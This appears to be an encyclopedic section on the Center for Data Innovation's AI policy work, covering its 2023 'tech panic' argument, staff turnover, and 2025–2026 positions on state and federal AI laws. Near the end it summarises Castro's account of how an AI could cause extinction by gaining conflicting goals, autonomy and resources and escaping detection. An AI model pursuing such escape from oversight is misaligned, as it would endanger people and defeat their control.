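OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 moved the debate to generative AI, which produces text, images and music. On April 17, 2023, Omaar published *Claims about Generative AI Replacing Jobs Are Hyperbolic and Misleading*. Two weeks later, Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, cited that article to support their claim that critics used needlessly emotional language about work. They added the example of a Vice story which reported that 80 percent of US workers would see their jobs affected, when the researchers had estimated that around 80 percent could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

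Grady and Castro set out a four-stage cycle that Castro and Alan McQuinn had developed in 2015 to describe fears about privacy. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people outside the field know about the technology, and fears are low. In "Rising Panic", activists, threatened industries, politicians and journalists spread alarm until it peaks. In "Deflating Fears", the public uses the technology and finds the warnings exaggerated. In "Moving On", the technology is ordinary and its critics have turned to something newer.

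Their historical cases were printed books, recorded sound and film. In 1884 the Boston Globe reported that two 14-year-old boys had left home after reading cheap novels. In 1927 a physician in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Herbert Samuel, the British home secretary, blamed films for juvenile delinquency in 1916, but in 1932 he told Parliament that cinema probably prevented more crime than it caused.

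Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage and recommended that governments pass no new laws aimed directly at it until the fourth. They objected in particular to amendments to the AI Act that would treat text generators as high-risk whatever people used them for. This was a fair criticism, since the original proposal had assigned risk by use. They were less fair when they wrote that critics had an incentive to exaggerate because alarm attracts funding. ITIF rejects that reasoning when others apply it to its own corporate donors.

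False alarms about earlier technologies do not show that a current alarm is false. Scott Alexander made this objection on the blog Astral Codex Ten to a similar argument, which compares fear of AI with old fears about coffee. One failed prediction shows only that such predictions can fail. A long list of them might justify more general skepticism, but then it matters how often warnings have been right. Grady and Castro's three examples from the creative sector cannot show this, because all were chosen because the panic passed. Tech Policy Press' *What Generative AI Reveals About the Limits of Technological Innovation* adds that it is premature to dismiss the concerns as moral panic while the lists of possible risks and benefits are still growing.

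Grady and Castro partly accepted the objection. They wrote that some past concerns were legitimate, and that the risks may have been real but society and markets adapted to them. This makes their advice to wait harder to defend, as their own example of recorded music shows. The American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records in 1942, then relented in return for royalties after a Senate hearing. By their account, the fears subsided only after that agreement. The musicians had won part of what they wanted during the panic, and their pressure was one way the industry adapted.

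## London, a new ITIF president and a changed staff, 2023–2026

From 2024 the Center ran its European work from London. By the end of 2026 nearly all the analysts from that period were no longer on its staff list, and Castro had become president of ITIF.

### European policy from London

Patrick Grady's first period at the Center ended around May 2023. Kir Nuthi, a senior policy analyst for European digital policy who had come from NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, stayed slightly longer. The last publication on her ITIF page, *Kir Nuthi*, is a set of comments from June 2, 2023, to Britain's competition regulator on AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. It is unclear whether she worked in Brussels or London.

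Ayesha Bhatti led the European work next. Her first article in ITIF's list of her publications is dated January 26, 2024, nearly eight months after Nuthi's last. Bhatti has a law degree from Nottingham, a master's in computer science from Birkbeck in London and a license to practice law in New York, and she had been a data scientist at a London consultancy (ITIF's *Ayesha Bhatti*). She began as a policy analyst, and by April 2025 ITIF's *Data Innovation* gave her title as head of digital policy for the UK and EU.

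Bhatti worked from London. Her profile on Sessionize, a website for conference speakers, lists London as her location and describes her as leading technology policy work in both London and Brussels. The Center may have kept an address or an occasional presence in Brussels, but there is no sign of an analyst living there after 2023.

Her colleague in 2024 was Justyna Lisinska, a policy analyst with a doctorate in web science who had been a research fellow at King's College London (Center for Data Innovation's *Justyna Lisinska*). In February 2025 the Center for Data Innovation (2025) advertised for a London analyst to work on UK and EU digital policy. Matthew Kilcoyne probably got the job, since his first article appeared on June 20, a month after the advertisement expired. He had been a senior policy adviser at the Open Data Institute and had run communications at the Adam Smith Institute,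 a free-market think tank (ITIF's *Matthew Kilcoyne*).

Much of Bhatti's work was about Britain. *Digital Transformation Should Be at the Heart of the UK's Economic Agenda* (Bhatti and Lisinska, 2024) recommended light-touch AI regulation, wider access to data and more training in digital skills. In 2025 Bhatti concentrated on copyright and wanted the UK to adopt a broad exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works to train AI without buying a license. On May 12 she published *If AI Training Is Theft, Then Everyone's a Thief*. The comparison in the title is weak because copyright law regulates copying, and a developer makes complete copies of works to train a model, while a person who reads a book does not copy it.

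A month later Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Bill without the AI and copyright rules that the House of Lords had repeatedly tried to add. In a statement from the Center for Data Innovation (2025), Bhatti welcomed this and praised ministers for promising evidence on the subject instead of "premature legislative obligations". It was only a partial success for her, because the government had promised further reports, not the exception she wanted.

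Bhatti argued in September 2024 that complex EU rules, including the AI Act, were causing large companies to delay AI products in Europe. When Kilcoyne wrote about the EU, he mostly argued against "digital sovereignty", the idea that Europe should depend less on American technology. He criticized the German state of Schleswig-Holstein for replacing Microsoft software with open-source tools, and the European Commission for reportedly planning to move from Microsoft's cloud service to a European one such as France's OVHcloud. He thought both decisions put politics ahead of cost and practicality, and that Europe's real rival was China.

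It is unclear exactly when Bhatti and Kilcoyne left. ITIF's page on the Center still listed Bhatti around August 2025, and Kilcoyne was still writing for the Center on December 12, 2025, according to an unofficial copy of its home page. The Center's website described Bhatti in the present tense in July 2026 and Kilcoyne in August, but old wording often stays on that site. By November 29 neither was on the Center's staff list.

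### Hodan Omaar and state AI laws

In Washington, Hodan Omaar rose to senior policy manager and became the Center's main voice on AI law. She also worked on data centers, quantum technology and exports of American AI. In February 2026, she opposed the GRID Act, a bill that would have imposed special requirements on data centers to protect households from higher electricity prices. She preferred to reward data centers that reduce their demand when the grid is under strain.

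Omaar's article of October 3, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, illustrates her approach. The law, SB 53, covers developers of the most powerful AI models and applies its strictest rules to those with at least $500 million in revenue. According to the summary on her ITIF page, she considered some of it constructive, including the duty to report safety incidents and the protection of whistleblowers. Her main objection was that a state had passed it, because if every state wrote its own law, companies would face different rules in each state and Congress would find it harder to agree on a national law.

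She repeated the objection in January 2026, when New York had its own AI safety law. Omaar argued that even small differences from California's version would force companies to do similar work twice without making AI safer (ITIF). But in March, New York dropped two provisions that set its definition of a covered model apart and adopted California's language. A later Illinois bill used the same definition, though companies may still have to report to several states.

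Omaar did not support every federal alternative. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a national AI law to end "regulatory interstate chaos". Omaar (2026) dismissed it in *Blackburn’s Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point* as "a mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech".

Omaar's last ITIF publication, on Japan's draft code for AI and intellectual property, is dated April 26, 2026. By July 31, the Center's website listed her as a former senior policy manager, so she left during those three months, after about six years. It is unclear where she went next.

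### Castro succeeds Atkinson

ITIF announced on September 16, 2025, that Castro would succeed Robert Atkinson as president. Atkinson planned to retire at the end of April 2026. The board chose Castro unanimously. He had joined ITIF in 2007, six years before the Center opened, and Atkinson credited him with building up the Center and helping to set ITIF's policy focus and communications strategy. Castro took office on May 4, 2026.

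Neither announcement named a new director for the Center, and the evidence on who has directed it since then is inconsistent:

| Source | Date | Castro's role at the Center |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF's announcement of the succession | September 16, 2025 | Serving as director |
| ITIF's announcement that he had taken office | May 4, 2026 | "Previously served" as vice president and director |
| The Center's page on ITIF's website | November 29, 2026 | Listed as president of ITIF, with nobody listed as director |
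| Castro's biography on ITIF's website | November 24, 2026 | "Is director" |
| Castro's biography on the Center's website | November 30, 2026 | "Is director" |

ITIF's wording in May is the best evidence that Castro gave up the directorship. But it mentioned the directorship and the vice presidency together, and ITIF may have meant "previously" to apply mainly to the vice presidency, which he certainly left. His later biography on ITIF's website lists the vice presidency as a past post and the directorship as a current one. That biography was clearly revised since May, because it calls him president. The biography on the Center's website has nearly the same wording, so it adds little independent support.

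Castro therefore probably still directs the Center, at least formally, and there is no sign of a named successor. But he has less time for it than before, and his articles in autumn 2026 ranged from South Korean rules for digital assets to regional technology hubs.

### The new staff

ITIF hired Michelle Lopes Maldonado as associate director of AI policy on June 1, 2026, about five weeks after Omaar's last publication. Maldonado, a Democrat, had just retired from the Virginia House of Delegates after three terms representing Manassas, Manassas Park and part of Prince William County. She had founded the legislature's technology caucus and was vice chair of a national task force of state legislators on AI, cybersecurity and privacy. Before entering politics, she practiced technology and government contracts law and was senior counsel and business development director at AOL (ITIF).

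The hiring announcement mentions only ITIF, but ITIF's *Michelle Lopes Maldonado* places her in the Center. She took over much of Omaar's subject but focused more on disputes over individual AI companies. In June she wrote about CNN's lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity, which CNN accused of reproducing its journalism almost word for word. In August, after a temporary shutdown of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, she asked Congress to define when the government may restrict access to an AI model.

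Two versions of the Center's page on ITIF's website show how much the staff changed. The newest article on the earlier version is from August 8, 2025.

| Person | About August 2025 | November 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Castro | Vice president of ITIF and director of the Center | President of ITIF |
| Ayesha Bhatti | Head of digital policy, UK and EU | Not listed |
| Hodan Omaar | Senior policy manager | Not listed |
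| Eli Clemens | Policy analyst | Not listed |
| Matthew Kilcoyne | Policy analyst | Not listed |
| Michelle Lopes Maldonado | Not listed | Associate director of AI policy |
| David Kertai | Not listed | Research assistant |

Not counting Castro, the Center's staff fell from four people to two. Clemens, a former Peace Corps volunteer in China, had worked on online retail and counterfeit goods and became a senior policy analyst. The last publication listed on his ITIF page, *Eli Clemens*, is from December 1, 2025. Kertai now writes about some of the same subjects. In the Center's *Agentic Commerce Needs Better Fraud Controls, Not More Friction* (2026), published on November 30, he wrote about AI agents that compare products and find deals for shoppers.

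Grady is not on the list, although he has written for the Center again. ITIF (2026) announced his return as its head of European tech on September 16. The Center published his next article two weeks later, so he wrote it as ITIF staff, not as an outside contributor. The Parliament Magazine lists him as EU policy manager at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, a post he probably held between his first period at the Center and his time at the Brussels consultancy. ITIF's announcement does not include his location, so it is unclear whether his return put an analyst back in Brussels.

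### Grady on open models

In *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet*, a 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, Grady argued that Europe should concentrate on open AI models, which outsiders can download and adapt. Most of these are "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters but keep the training data and some of the code private. Grady thought Europe had little chance of matching the best closed models. Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75 percent in the United States, and he cited an estimate that building a leading closed model would cost more than €800 billion over three years.

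Grady wrote that open models were only about four months behind closed ones. European companies such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs already made popular open models. He wanted the EU to remove regulatory and procurement barriers and to help build open models that were not tied to any one country, as an alternative to China's.

Grady's argument is more favorable to European ambitions than Kilcoyne's articles of the year before, but the two positions are compatible. Kilcoyne objected to governments choosing open-source or European products for political reasons, while Grady wanted a shared pool of models to which American companies would also contribute. The weak point in Grady's case is that the four-month gap applies to the best open models anywhere, and he described China's as the ones with a global following. European developers would need a great deal of computing power to catch up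 with those too.

### Federal rules for the most powerful models

Maldonado's first major statement for the Center came on June 5, 2026, four days after her appointment. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had just released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws that regulate their use (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

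Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, called the draft "one of the most serious federal attempts yet" at a national framework. She approved of its transparency requirements for the most powerful systems, its audits by licensed outside verifiers, and its single federal standard in place of conflicting state ones. According to ITIF (2026), she also asked for clearer accountability for the auditors and a way to update the computing-power threshold at which the law would apply.

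In 2023, Grady and Castro had advised governments to pass no laws aimed directly at generative AI until the panic was over, but by 2026 the Center supported binding duties for a few large developers. The draft combined such duties with federal limits on state laws, which the Center had wanted for longer. In July 2025, it had called Congress's refusal to suspend state AI regulation a missed opportunity.

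AI safety groups objected to this exchange. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding the states a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn the minimum protection that state laws now provide into a maximum, and that states had repeatedly acted on technology while Congress stalled. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI so far, but thought that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too many state laws.

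The two sides agree on many of the federal duties but disagree about whether to limit state regulation in exchange. The Center is right that different rules in many states can be expensive, but the recent history of these laws supports Carson's position. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so states had passed versions of its safety duties first. Omaar herself had praised two parts of California's law. If Congress had suspended state regulation in 2025, as the Center wanted, there might have been much less state law to base the draft on.

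### What counts as a frontier model

On August 28, Maldonado returned to these laws' definition of a "frontier" model in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The three state laws and the federal draft set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth as high, but a developer can avoid the extra duties by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

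The American figure comes from an executive order President Biden issued in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Maldonado cited a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models would pass it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If so, a threshold meant for a few exceptional systems would also cover many ordinary ones.

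It could also miss dangerous models. A developer can use distillation to train a small model to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing after training, when they answer a question. Two equally capable models could therefore fall under different rules.

Maldonado wanted Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly in consultation with industry. In June she had asked only for an adjustable compute threshold. The new proposal resembles an option Barczentewicz and Mueller suggested for the AI Act in 2021, which was to define AI by what a system can do.

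Her argument about small but capable models is the stronger of the two. The projection of 200 models exaggerates the burden on developers, because the strictest American rules apply only to companies with large revenues, and one such company may release many models. A capability test would also be harder to apply, because a developer can calculate in advance how much computation it will use but has to train and test a model to learn what it can do. It might be better to keep a compute threshold as a first filter and add capability tests for models below it.

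### Castro on safety and slowing down

In September 2026, several prominent people in AI called for slower development. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building advanced AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Castro called it "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026), arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families.

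Castro answered the warnings on September 16 in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). He argued that the 10 percent figure had no empirical basis, since no AI system had ever tried to eliminate humanity and no model could translate present capabilities into a probability of extinction. To cause extinction, an AI would have to become far more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection and then overcome every remaining barrier. Researchers had shown parts of this sequence in controlled settings, but he saw little evidence that all of it would happen in the real world.

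Castro still wanted governments and the companies to test for dangerous capabilities, improve containment and monitoring, and fund research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (understanding how it works inside). He thought slowing development might also slow safety work, because more capable AI could help with this research, for example by finding security flaws.

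The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it also prevents Castro from showing that the risk is small. His comparison with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole, has a similar problem. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had produced more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, but there is no comparable natural experiment for superintelligent AI. Castro's argument that progress helps safety depends on whether the tools for controlling AI systems improve faster than the systems themselves, and he offered no evidence that they do.

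The article does support ITIF's claim to be independent of its donors. Castro was disagreeing with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had both backed a slower pace. Anthropic and Google's parent company both give money to ITIF.

Castro described a choice between two bipartisan alliances in *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, which the Center for Data Innovation published on November 16, 2026. Progressive Democrats could join populist Republicans to restrain technology companies and slow AI down, or pragmatic members of both parties could work to speed up its adoption. He favored the second alliance, with "sensible safeguards" and public investment in research, infrastructure and worker training.
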